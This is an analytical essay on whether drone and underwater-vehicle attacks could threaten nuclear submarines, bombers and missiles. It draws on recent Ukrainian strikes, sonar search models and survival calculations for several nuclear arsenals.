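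Even then, Russia would have about 1,000 warheads left on its land-based missiles and the two submarines, more than enough for devastating retaliation. The attacker would also have to succeed on the same day at Gadzhiyevo, near the Barents Sea, and at Rybachiy, on the Pacific coast. Russia is adding a pier and an underground warhead store at Rybachiy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrades to Russia's Nuclear-Capable Submarine Fleet*. More boats and warheads there would make the base a more valuable target.

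Small fleets are especially vulnerable to attacks in port. Britain keeps one submarine on patrol while the other three are in port, in refit or training. If an attack destroyed those three, the boat at sea could still ruin an attacker's cities, but Britain would have no other nuclear weapons. Suppose each boat has a one in ten chance of being unable to retaliate because of a fault, a lost radio link or an enemy trailing it. With two boats at sea, the chance that neither could retaliate would fall to one in a hundred, provided the failures are independent, but Britain would have no second boat to send after such an attack.

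The surviving submarine would also have to return to port. Some recent British patrols have lasted more than six months, but food and the crew's endurance limit how long a submarine can stay at sea, and replacing one takes many years. A successful attack on the port could therefore end continuous patrols without the attacker finding a submarine at sea. Britain would have months to prepare for the gap, so such an attack would be a poor way to disarm it in a sudden war, but it could still badly damage British confidence in the force.

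A navy that expects trouble can send more submarines to sea. France reportedly had three of its four ballistic missile submarines at sea in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. A surprise attack would therefore do the most damage before a crisis began, as it would against bombers and mobile launchers.

### The attack at Novorossiysk

In December 2025 Ukraine attacked a Kilo-class submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk, a Russian naval base on the Black Sea. Kilos run on diesel engines and batteries and carry no nuclear ballistic missiles. Russia uses most of its Black Sea Kilos to fire Kalibr cruise missiles at Ukraine.

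The Security Service of Ukraine claimed in *SSU hits russian submarine in Novorossiysk* that Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had caused "critical damage" to the submarine and effectively put it out of action. It valued the boat at about $400 million. Russia acknowledged that an underwater drone had attacked the base but denied any damage to ships, submarines or crews, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe.

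Satellite images confirm an explosion close to the submarine but do not confirm a hit on its hull. TWZ's *Aftermath Of Ukraine's Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* (2025) reports that the blast destroyed a large piece of the pier, less than 20 metres from the visible end of the boat. Part of a Kilo's stern lies under water, so the true distance to the hull was probably shorter. Radio Liberty's Russian service estimated the distance at several dozen metres, according to *Journalists show aftermath of Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's Novorossiysk port* (Hubina, 2025).

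The Maritime Executive's *Satellite Imaging Shows Ukrainian Drone Hit Pier, Not Russian Sub* (2025) concludes that the drone struck a corner of the pier. The grey-black debris in the Ukrainian video would fit an explosion that threw up sediment as well as water. According to the article, this supports the Russian denial but does not prove it, partly because Russia's video of the submarine left out the stern, which was nearest the blast.

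A near miss can disable a submarine because water carries a pressure wave well, and the shock can break machinery inside an intact hull. Euromaidan Press cites Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, who found that mines can damage a submarine's internal systems from several tens of metres away, depending on the depth and the size of the charge. Nobody outside Ukraine's services seems to know how much explosive the Sub Sea Baby carried. Other Ukrainian underwater drones may carry 100 to 450 kilograms. By the cube-root rule for explosions, a 450-kilogram charge would produce the same peak pressure at 33 metres as a 100-kilogram charge at 20 metres.

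The submarine's lack of movement after the attack is better evidence of damage than the pictures of the explosion. Plunkett and Barton (2025), in *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*, noted that the submarine appeared to sit low at the stern, and that it stayed in place while Russia moved two boats moored nearby. It was still there on 19 January 2026, according to The Insider's *Russian submarine attacked by Ukrainian drones in Novorossiysk*. An undamaged submarine might also stay in port for five weeks, but Russia had an obvious reason to move this one away from a wrecked pier.

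By June the evidence for lasting damage looked weaker. Trevithick (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Ballistic Missile Submarines Are Now Cocooned In Nets*, quotes a British government assessment of a satellite image from 13 June. The image showed all four of the Black Sea Fleet's Kilos submerged inside the harbour with only their conning towers above the water. Four days later they were back on the surface at their moorings.

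Whichever boat Ukraine attacked was therefore probably able to flood and empty its ballast tanks six months later. That is much less demanding than diving at sea, so the boat may still have been unfit for operations. But Ukraine's navy had counted it as lost. The day after the announcement, a navy spokesman said Russia had three submarines left in the Black Sea, two of them able to fire cruise missiles (Plunkett, Dee and colleagues, *Novorossiysk base protection, Ukrainian capabilities in focus after attack on submarine*). The attack most likely damaged the boat without destroying it, but the severity of the damage is unknown.

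The boat's identity is also uncertain. The Insider cites Frederik Van Lokeren, a former Belgian naval officer, who thought it was most likely the *Alrosa*, an older Kilo. Euromaidan Press lists the *Alrosa* as unable to fire Kalibrs. If both are right, the attack did not reduce Russia's missile raids, and the Ukrainian description of the target was wrong.

The drone's route into the harbour matters more for nuclear forces than the damage it did. Russia had built barriers across the entrance, mainly against surface drone boats, but Ukraine's video shows the entrance open. The drone may have gone through the gap or under a barrier. The video also seems to come from a fixed camera inside the port, so Ukraine had a source of intelligence there, much as it had people inside Russia for Operation Spiderweb.

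Ukraine's one clear success against a submarine in port relied on heavier weapons. Its missiles badly damaged the Kilo-class *Rostov-on-Don* at Sevastopol in September 2023. Long repairs keep a submarine in a place the enemy already knows. According to Euromaidan Press, Russia spent about nine months repairing the boat, Ukraine hit it again in June 2024, and it sank that August.

### Nets over ballistic-missile submarines

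Russia has begun to put anti-drone nets over submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles. In May 2026 satellite images showed fine netting over two Borei-class boats at Rybachiy, 7,400 kilometres from Ukraine. Each boat carries 16 intercontinental missiles, according to Naval News' *Russian Nuclear Submarines, Thousands of Miles From Ukraine, Get Anti-Drone Defenses* (2026). By 4 August nets covered more than six submarines at the base, according to *Russia adds anti-drone nets to Pacific Fleet submarines* (2026). The submarines were of several types, and Defense Mirror's *Russia Deploys Anti-Drone Nets Over Nuclear Submarine at Kamchatka Base* describes one that appears to carry cruise missiles.

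A photograph of a school visit to Gadzhiyevo shows nets over the front, sail and missile compartment of two older Delta IV-class submarines, according to The Barents Observer's *Northern Fleet deploys anti-drone nets over nuclear submarines*. A naval school in Murmansk published the photograph on its website, then quickly removed it. One of the submarines appears to be the *Yekaterinburg*, which Russia withdrew from service in 2020 and which probably has no weapons on board. An out-of-service submarine under a net might still draw an attack away from a working one, but the photograph doesn't show whether Russia intended this.

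The nets are best suited to stopping small quadcopters like those in Spiderweb. A quadcopter carrying a few kilograms of explosive would be very unlikely to sink a large submarine, but it might damage the sonar, masts or missile hatches. Naval News also reports that some Russian submarines have a metal mesh over the bridge, apparently to keep drones from dropping bombs through an open hatch into the control room.

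The Barents Observer doubts that the nets would do much against long-range drones carrying tens of kilograms of explosive. Netting above the waterline also would not stop an underwater drone like the one at Novorossiysk. Rybachiy also has floating booms around its piers, which can obstruct drone boats on the surface. Satellite images would not necessarily show any underwater barriers.

Kristian Åtland, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, told The Barents Observer that ballistic-missile submarines remain unlikely targets for Ukraine. He sees the nets as a precaution that reflects growing concern about drones, "rather than a specific or immediate risk". The nets' locations support his interpretation, because after Spiderweb Russian commanders had reason to think that distance would not protect Gadzhiyevo or Rybachiy from smuggled drones.

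As of June 2026 nobody had reported a drone attack on warships at bases on the Kola Peninsula, where Gadzhiyevo lies, and that still appeared to be true in late November. Early reports of an attack on the Northern Fleet during Spiderweb were wrong. Humpert (2025) explains in *Russia's Northern Fleet Not Targeted by Massive Ukrainian Drone Attack* that a video said to show smoke over the fleet's headquarters at Severomorsk actually showed the Olenya air base, 90 kilometres to the south.

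Long-range drones have since come closer. On 11 November 2026 Ukraine sent drones towards the Vitino oil terminal, on the southern side of the Kola Peninsula and about 2,000 kilometres north of Ukraine. Satellite fire data suggest that they failed to reach it (Staalesen, 2026, *Ukrainian drones targeted oil terminal on Kola Peninsula*). The nets are least likely to stop drones that fly this far.

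Russia's other northern ports are under more direct threat. According to Staalesen's *Navy Day without ships* (2026), a drone reportedly damaged the corvette *Boikiy* at Kronstadt, near St Petersburg, on 3 June. In July, the Northern Fleet held its annual celebrations entirely on shore, without the usual display of ships and submarines. In November, Militarnyi's *Drones Strike Russian Baltic Fleet Base in Kaliningrad Region for First Time* (2026) reported explosions and the sound of drones at Baltiysk.

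### The sinking at Benghazi

On 22 November 2026 Ukrainian drone boats sank the *Merkury*, a Russian corvette, at a pier in Benghazi, in eastern Libya. The ship had been there for several days to take on fuel and supplies, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026). Satellite images show it capsized with only the bow above water, whereas the result of the attack on the submarine at Novorossiysk is in doubt.

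President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had used seven drone boats against the *Merkury* and a cargo ship off the coast, according to Al-Monitor's *Ukraine claims it sank Russian warship off Libya* (2026). An initial investigation found that defenders destroyed at least four boats and that two hit the corvette, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Altman and Rogoway's *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026). If so, stopping two-thirds of the boats sent against the corvette was not enough to save it. Seven boats would cost about $2 million at the price quoted for the Magura V5, but these were a different type, which Sutton's *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (2026) identifies from a photograph as the Sea Baby II.

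Accounts conflict about where the boats came from. The Associated Press reported that Ukrainian forces launched them from a base in western Libya, while Ukraine's security service said they came from a mothership at sea. In *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) say a mothership is more likely than not, but point out that Ukraine would have good reason to mislead people about the launch site.

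For an attack on a submarine base, a mothership would matter more than a friendly shore like the one in Libya. A ship can carry short-range boats to distant coasts, much as trucks carried the quadcopters in Spiderweb. But Benghazi was a foreign commercial port where a warship had stopped for supplies. A mothership attacking Gadzhiyevo or Rybachiy would have to approach through waters near a major Russian fleet, and its boats would then have to enter a defended inlet.

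## Finding submarines at sea

Once a ballistic-missile submarine has left port and dived, satellites can no longer photograph it. An attacker has to search for it mainly by sound, because seawater carries sound much farther than light or radio waves.

### Sound, magnetism and wakes

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so the submarine's crew may not know anyone is listening. But a single array of microphones shows only the direction of a sound, and modern submarines make very little noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, even from other nuclear submarines, that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French ballistic-missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

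Submarines make much more noise when they move fast. Stefanick reproduces the results of a 2021 Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

| Sensor | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
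| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The ranges vary so widely because temperature, depth, the seabed and background noise affect how well sound carries. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the crew can detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives them time to leave. Navies can reduce this problem by placing the receivers away from the source. The crew then knows where the pulse came from but not where the silent receivers are.

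A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect the same hull from ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ordinary magnetometer can detect a ballistic-missile submarine with low residual magnetism at a few hundred metres. A superconducting quantum sensor could extend this range to a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit of sensitivity could perhaps reach ten kilometres. These figures probably overstate the range at sea, because natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are far larger than the submarine's signal.

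A moving submarine leaves a wake of turbulence and slightly altered temperature, which sometimes reaches the surface and shows up in satellite radar images. The effect is strongest when the boat is fast and shallow, but a ballistic-missile submarine on patrol is usually slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably track one in the open ocean. Satellite lasers can probe the upper layers of the sea, but clouds block them.

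An attacker can skip the search by waiting outside a port and following a submarine as it leaves. American attack submarines did this to Soviet boats during the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The tactic worked because the American boats were quieter than the Soviet ones and fast enough to keep up. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. A submarine's crew can also expose any boat that is following them by sailing past friendly sensors.

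### What a hundred cheap vehicles could find

If an uncrewed underwater vehicle detected every submarine within one kilometre on either side, it would search a strip two kilometres wide. At 5 knots (9.3 km/h), it would travel 222 kilometres and sweep about 444 square kilometres a day. A hundred such vehicles would sweep about 44,400 square kilometres a day, or 3.2 per cent of a sea of 1.4 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Barents Sea.

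The submarine is moving too, and may enter water that a vehicle has already searched. If its movements are unrelated to those of the vehicles, the chance that at least one of them meets it is

P = 1 − exp(−area swept / area of sea).

With these numbers, P is about 3 per cent a day. The vehicles would need 22 days for an even chance of meeting the submarine and about three months for a 95 per cent chance. An orderly sweep would find a stationary object in about one month.

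| Situation | Change in the assumptions | Chance of meeting the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Sea of 1.4 million sq km | None | 3% a day |
| Noisier submarine | Vehicles detect it across 20 km | 27% a day |
| Tip-off | All 100 vehicles search the right 20,000 sq km | 89% a day |
| Strait 250 km wide | Vehicles wait in a line across it | 80% per crossing |
| American patrol area | 300 million sq km to search | 0.015% a day |

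A tip-off helps less than the table suggests, because the vehicles have to reach the search area first. If they were spread evenly over the sea, only one or two would be inside the 20,000 square kilometres to be searched when the alert came. The others might be hundreds of kilometres away and no faster than the submarine. Aircraft could drop sensors there sooner, if the planes could survive over the area.

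Cheap vehicles work better in a strait, where they can wait for the submarine to come to them. But the 80 per cent figure assumes that all the vehicles stay in place despite the currents, and the whole model assumes perfect detection with no false alarms. A one-kilometre range may also be optimistic, because it is the lowest figure in the Chinese study for an array towed by a ship, and a small vehicle cannot tow such a long array.

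The last row uses Fetter and Sankaran's estimate of the area where American submarines can patrol within range of targets in Russia. They calculate that scanning it once a day would take 100,000 underwater vehicles or 10,000 uncrewed aircraft, even with a reliable sensor that reached five kilometres. At $430,000 each, the price quoted for Ukraine's Marichka, the underwater vehicles would cost $43 billion. A rich state could afford that, but it would also have to recharge, repair and communicate with about as many vehicles as there are ships at sea worldwide. If the vehicles searched at random, each submarine would still have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection on any given day.

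### Speed, batteries and communication

An attacker that wants to destroy several submarines at once has to keep track of the ones it has already found. In the 1.4-million-square-kilometre sea, the chance of meeting two particular submarines on the same day is about one in a thousand. After a day without contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 155,000 square kilometres.

Few uncrewed underwater vehicles could follow a submarine for long. Russia's Surrogat-V, designed to accompany submarines and imitate them, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. At 5 knots it would cover that distance in about six days, while a submarine can stay out for months. Drag rises with roughly the square of speed, so doubling the speed would cut the range to about a quarter. Gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, can stay at sea for months but travel more slowly than a person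 walks. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that trailing a ballistic-missile submarine would take a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle, which would be expensive.

A vehicle that uses passive sonar also has to use a series of directions to work out how far away the submarine is. To do this, it must either manoeuvre much more nimbly than the submarine or combine its readings with those of other vehicles. Underwater, the vehicles would have to communicate by sound, which carries little data, takes over a minute to travel 100 kilometres and may reveal their positions. A vehicle that surfaces to use its radio can report quickly but may lose the submarine.

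The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more optimistic about finding submarines. It argues that swarms of uncrewed vessels could eventually trail submarines or form an ocean-wide surveillance net, and that underwater stations could recharge the vehicles and relay their data, but it accepts that real-time transmission from deep water is still "a distant aspiration". Surface drones avoid some of these difficulties because they can use radio and carry more fuel, but a defender can find them with radar.

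A vehicle that keeps up with a submarine still has to destroy it or call in something that can. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy's Excalibur, an extra-large uncrewed submarine, launched an American Mk 48 torpedo off Scotland in September 2026. *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K.* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the launch as a first for both countries. An uncrewed vehicle can therefore carry a weapon powerful enough to sink a submarine. But a Mk 48 weighs more than one and a half tonnes, so the vehicle has to be large and expensive, and finding a quiet submarine is much harder than launching a torpedo.

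Even an attacker using nuclear weapons would need to know a submarine's recent position. A submarine moving at 5 knots travels more than four kilometres during a ballistic missile's 30-minute flight. Defense One (2020) cites an estimate that reliably sinking a submarine might require a warhead of at least one megaton.

### Quiet American boats and louder Chinese ones

The American Ohio class is probably the quietest class of nuclear submarine in the world, according to Stefanick, and the United States is building an even quieter replacement. Ohio-class submarines patrol alone, without ships or aircraft to protect them, because the size of the ocean makes searching for them impractical.

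China's Type 094 is easier to detect. CSIS calls it "two magnitudes noisier" than American and Russian ballistic-missile submarines. If that means 100 times the sound power, and the sound spreads evenly in all directions, a sensor could detect the Type 094 at ten times the distance. In the search model, this raises the daily chance of being found from 3 per cent to 27 per cent.

Other public evidence on the Type 094's noise is mixed. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated it as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, but a Chinese source from the early 2000s said it was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Chinese experts think the newer Type 094A is quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's ballistic-missile submarines once a crisis began. The Type 094 is probably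 much louder than an American boat, but nobody outside the navies concerned can say by how much.

CSIS expects that in a crisis, American and allied forces would confine these submarines to bastions, defended waters near China's coast. From there, even China's newest submarine missile, the JL-3, could not reach most of the United States. Russia also protects its submarines in bastions, using aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. Stefanick cites reports that one Russian seabed sonar lies 160 kilometres offshore.

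In a bastion, the hunter is also at risk of detection. If the hunter finds the submarine at an average rate a, and the defender finds the hunter at rate b, the chance that the defender succeeds first is

b / (a + b).

If a hunter has a 3 per cent chance each day of finding the submarine, and the defender has a 9 per cent chance each day of finding the hunter, the defender finds the hunter first about three times out of four. An attacker can accept that risk more easily with cheap uncrewed vehicles than with a crewed submarine, and can send many of them. But the defender can buy cheap vehicles too, recharge them nearby and use active sonar without worrying about revealing their positions. Stefanick thinks that for roughly the same money, China could keep far more uncrewed vehicles protecting its submarines than the United States and its allies could keep hunting those submarines. Some of the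 defender's vehicles could be decoys that play recordings of a real submarine.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

The main scientific case that submarines will no longer be able to hide comes from the Australian National University (ANU). In *Transparent Oceans*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues asked whether future science and technology would make the oceans transparent. They concluded that the advantages of ballistic-missile submarines "are likely to evaporate" over the following 30 years, according to a co-author's summary, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020). Rose Gottemoeller made a similar forecast in *The Standstill Conundrum*. She had doubted that anyone could expose American submarines until progress in quantum sensing made her wonder.

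People who expect the sea to become transparent usually expect this to come from combining several kinds of signal. Armed Forces Press (2025) describes a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) combines data on faint ripples, temperature changes, magnetic disturbances and vibrations in seabed cables. A submarine designer who suppressed one of these signals would still have to deal with the others. Some military planners have made transparency a goal. In UK Defence Journal's *Submarines to face tighter freedom of manoeuvre*, a NATO speaker says the alliance's Digital Ocean programme mainly aims "to make the sea transparent".

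Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) makes the strongest recent case against the view that new technology will make submarines easy to find. Sanchez examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only in an "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" way. He thinks a threat to ballistic-missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Stefanick reaches the same conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond, because he expects new technology to protect submarines more quickly and cheaply than it threatens them.

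Much of the disagreement is about whether many weak signals can be combined into a reliable track. Most non-acoustic signals fade within a few kilometres, so an attacker would need enormous numbers of sensors to combine them across an ocean. False alarms are also a problem, as in the search for mobile launchers, and above a certain density they can make tracking fail even with unlimited computing power. AI is the most likely source of error in Sanchez's forecast because it is improving quickly, but better software cannot remove the need to put sensors near the submarine.

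Fetter and Sankaran's assessment is closer to Sanchez's than to the Australian one. They conclude that quantum magnetometers "would not make the oceans transparent" or allow searches of wide areas, though they might detect very quiet submarines in a narrow passage such as the Luzon Strait. They think it is conceivable that underwater vehicles with quantum sensors and machine learning could greatly improve American tracking, but nobody has demonstrated this in operation. A submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

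The sea may become harder to search. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) objects that predictions that the oceans will become transparent assume that ocean conditions stay constant. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* reports that sound bends differently as surface waters warm, which may leave more "shadow zones" that sonar cannot reach.

Budgets also influence the debate. Defense One argued in 2020 that alarm about transparent oceans really served to justify new American land-based missiles. Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad*, by the former Pentagon official Paul Amato, does cite the threat to submarines as a reason to keep enough missiles and bombers. The council's donors include the company building both the new missile and the new bomber. But Amato claims only that drones threaten to make American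 submarines "incrementally easier" to find, and he writes that the ocean's vastness may limit the danger in the near term.

Sceptics of ocean transparency have the better evidence when the submarine is quiet and in the open ocean. The case for transparency is stronger for noisy submarines and for any submarine that has to pass through a strait.

### Programmes and trials in 2025 and 2026

Navies are investing in uncrewed systems for hunting submarines mostly to support their crewed ships and submarines. Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme will begin with Atlantic Net, a network of underwater vehicles and sensors in the North Atlantic, and later connect it to frigates, aircraft and attack submarines, according to Defense Magazine's *Beyond the Attack Submarine*. The US Navy is interested in vehicles that a submarine can launch and recover through its torpedo tubes, as Naval News' *US Navy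 Seeks ‘Seabed Superiority’ in Undersea Warfare Push* reports.

Britain, Australia and the United States are also testing uncrewed anti-submarine systems through their AUKUS partnership. For the anti-submarine part of a week of trials off San Diego in autumn 2026, Britain contributed 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two targets. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reports that a deployable anti-submarine sensor and a high-resolution sonar should be available for the three countries' underwater vehicles from 2027. It gives no figures for how often the vessels found the targets, at what distance or with how many false alarms. An earlier six-week AUKUS exercise, Lanternfish, dealt with mines and the protection of seabed infrastructure, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance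 tech* (2026), so it provides little evidence about tracking submarines.

China is pursuing similar technology under a strategy it calls Transparent Ocean. Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*, counts at least five models of extra-large underwater vehicle that the Chinese navy has in service or in development. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. During exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and the tracks of ships and aircraft in real time. Graham and Singer call this an early demonstration of a mature, automated system for finding and attacking submarines, but sharing data in a planned exercise is much easier than finding an American submarine that is trying to hide. In testimony to a US congressional commission,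 Horowitz (2026) judged that China had the ambition to challenge American undersea power, "though not yet the capacity".

Secrecy makes it hard to check how well any of these programmes work. If a navy published its detection ranges or admitted a failure, enemy crews could work out how far away to stay or where to hide. The Chinese figures for the Miyako Strait are unusually detailed, but they are predictions rather than measurements, and they cover large American arrays rather than cheap vehicles.

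## Could cheap weapons disarm a nuclear state?

A state that loses its parked bombers may still have missiles and submarines, so whether an attack has disarmed it depends on the whole force. For each type of delivery system, let N be the number the state owns, f the chance that an attacker finds any one of them, and d the chance that the attacker destroys it once found. The expected number of survivors is the sum, over all types, of

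N × (1 − f × d).

An attacker who found 90 per cent of 100 launchers, and destroyed 90 per cent of those, would leave 19 on average.

Destroying most of a force is far easier than destroying all of it. Suppose a better-prepared attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, independently of the others. Ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. Against a force of ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all is 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each one.

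### Failures that launchers share

Real launchers often share a garrison, a warhead store or a communications network, so one weakness can disable many at once. In every row of this table, the attacker eliminates 90% of the force on average.

| Force | How it fails | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | Each independently | 10 | 0.003% |
| 10 launchers | Each independently | 1 | 35% |
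| 100 launchers in 10 garrisons | Each garrison as a unit | 10 | 35% |
| 100 launchers on one network | All together, if the attacker penetrates the network | 10 | 90% |

Even an unlikely shared failure can account for most of the risk of losing the whole force. If there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker has found a way to disable the entire force, the chance that nothing survives is at least 5 per cent, nearly 1,900 times what it would be if failures were independent.

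The command network is the most worrying shared weakness, because a missile that survives but never receives an order cannot retaliate. States therefore build in duplicates. In a March 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, former White House official Nikita Lalwani said that American nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, and that some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Russia has three missile systems that can transmit launch codes as a back-up, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

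Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. These arrangements make a total failure less likely, but outsiders cannot quantify the remaining risk.

### Russia and the United States

The table compares five arsenals as of January 2026. Most of the figures come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

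| State | Usable warheads | Missile silos | Mobile missile launchers | Ballistic-missile submarines usually at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 400 | none | 8–10 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 126 | 198 intercontinental | 1–2, perhaps more |
| China | 620 | up to 343 | 132 intercontinental, 300 shorter-range | about 1 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none known | about 126, all short- or medium-range | none |
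| North Korea | about 60 | none known | hundreds | none |

Suppose an enemy attacks Russia with cheap drones alone and does far better than any drone attack so far. It destroys every bomber and every submarine in port, finds 90 per cent of the mobile launchers and destroys 90 per cent of those it finds. It cannot find the two submarines at sea, and its drones' warheads are too small to break open silos.

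| Part of the Russian force | Deployed warheads | Chance found × chance destroyed | Expected surviving warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 334 | 1 × 0 | 334 |
| Mobile missiles | 558 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 106 |
| Submarines in port | 584 | 1 × 1 | 0 |
| Submarines at sea | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Bombers | 200 | 1 × 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,796 | | 560 |

Russia would still have about 560 warheads. If it also lost every mobile launcher to a shared weakness, it would have about 454. In the threshold model of first-strike stability, the attacker's expected loss, L1, would change little in either case. The figure for silos may be somewhat high, because satellite images suggest that one regiment has removed its missiles to make way for newer ones.

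The same attack would do even less to the United States. Its 400 silo missiles carry one warhead each and its submarines at sea carry a total of 700 to 900, so it would keep at least 1,100 warheads even if it lost every bomber.

More than half of the Russian weapons that survive in this calculation are in silos, although strategists usually regard silos as the part of a force most exposed to a nuclear attack. Drones might damage equipment above ground and delay a launch, but the missile in the silo would survive.

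### China and the CSIS calculation

CSIS has calculated how many Chinese intercontinental missiles would survive an American nuclear strike now and in 2035. The calculation builds on a model from *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), an article by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. CSIS did not model a drone attack.

CSIS assumed that the silos would be attacked with one of the two main types of American submarine-launched warhead, and took warhead accuracy and silo hardness from earlier studies. It found that China should not expect any of its present silos to survive. In 2035, with far more missiles carrying warheads in peacetime, at most two or three would survive. These results assume that China does not fire the missiles before the attack lands.

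The mobile missiles survive better, but only if China has warning. In the model, China moves its launchers from their garrisons to underground sites during a crisis, and American sensors could detect them at several points. CSIS took the probabilities of detection from Wu's study and assumed that by 2035 every missile brigade now deployed or in development would have all its launchers. Very few launchers would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. With the force on high alert, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

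That last result also assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China estimates cautiously how many of its warheads would work. The chances of detection are estimates, and small errors in them matter. If the United States destroyed every launcher it found, a detection rate ten percentage points lower would mean that about 13 more of China's present 132 launchers survived.

CSIS does not conclude that the United States could safely attack. Thirty 425-kiloton warheads would devastate American cities, and the United States would have to hold back perhaps half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, half of about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads is 835, and assigning two to each of 343 silos would use 686. The remaining 149 would be barely more than one for each mobile intercontinental launcher, but a barrage against a launcher whose position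 is uncertain might take a dozen. CSIS calls limiting the damage from Chinese retaliation "a very difficult mission", and attributes China's weakness to its own choice of forces rather than to a general vulnerability of nuclear weapons.

A drone attack would reverse the result for silos. On the same assumptions as in the Russian example, with one submarine at sea, the surviving missiles and submarines would be those assigned about 270 of China's 481 longer-range warheads, including about 220 for silo missiles. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had only about 34 warheads deployed in January 2026 and stored nearly all the rest separately. They also estimate that it has about 150 warheads for its 320 newest silos. After a surprise attack, China would have to bring many of its warheads out of storage before it could use them. Drones could attack the lorries carrying them, though the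 attacks would have to continue for as long as China kept trying to move warheads.

Wu's work explains why China accepted such weak forces for so long. He modelled Soviet attacks in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in each case. He concluded that China needed very little certainty of retaliation to feel that deterrence worked. His earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described this approach as "first strike uncertainty", in which China tries to keep an enemy from being confident of complete success. On this view, the average number of surviving weapons matters less than the chance that none survive. An attacker with a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all still faces a 65 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation.

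### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan has no known silos and no nuclear missiles at sea. Its 126 missile launchers and 36 nuclear-capable aircraft are all soft targets, so cheap drones could in principle destroy any of them. If an attacker destroyed every aircraft and, as in the other examples, 81 per cent of the launchers, about 24 launchers would survive. The chance of losing all 126 would be effectively zero, as long as the loss of one launcher did not make the loss of others more likely.

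Pakistan's warheads may be the weak point, because it keeps them in storage facilities separate from its launchers, and there are surely far fewer facilities than launchers. If there were ten facilities, and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of cutting each one off before any warheads left, it would have a 35 per cent chance of preventing retaliation altogether, however many launchers survived. Small drones could not destroy a well-protected facility, so they would have to keep its exits closed, which is much harder than a single attack. Pakistan could reduce the danger by moving warheads out early in a crisis, but they would then be harder to guard.

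North Korea has the opposite arrangement, with many more launchers than warheads. If it put 60 warheads on 60 launchers and scattered them among hundreds of others, an attacker who could not tell them apart would have to hunt for them all. With a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would miss six nuclear missiles on average and have only a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying all 60. If North Korea kept the warheads in six bunkers instead, an attacker with the same 90 per cent chance against each bunker would have a 53 per cent chance of destroying them all.

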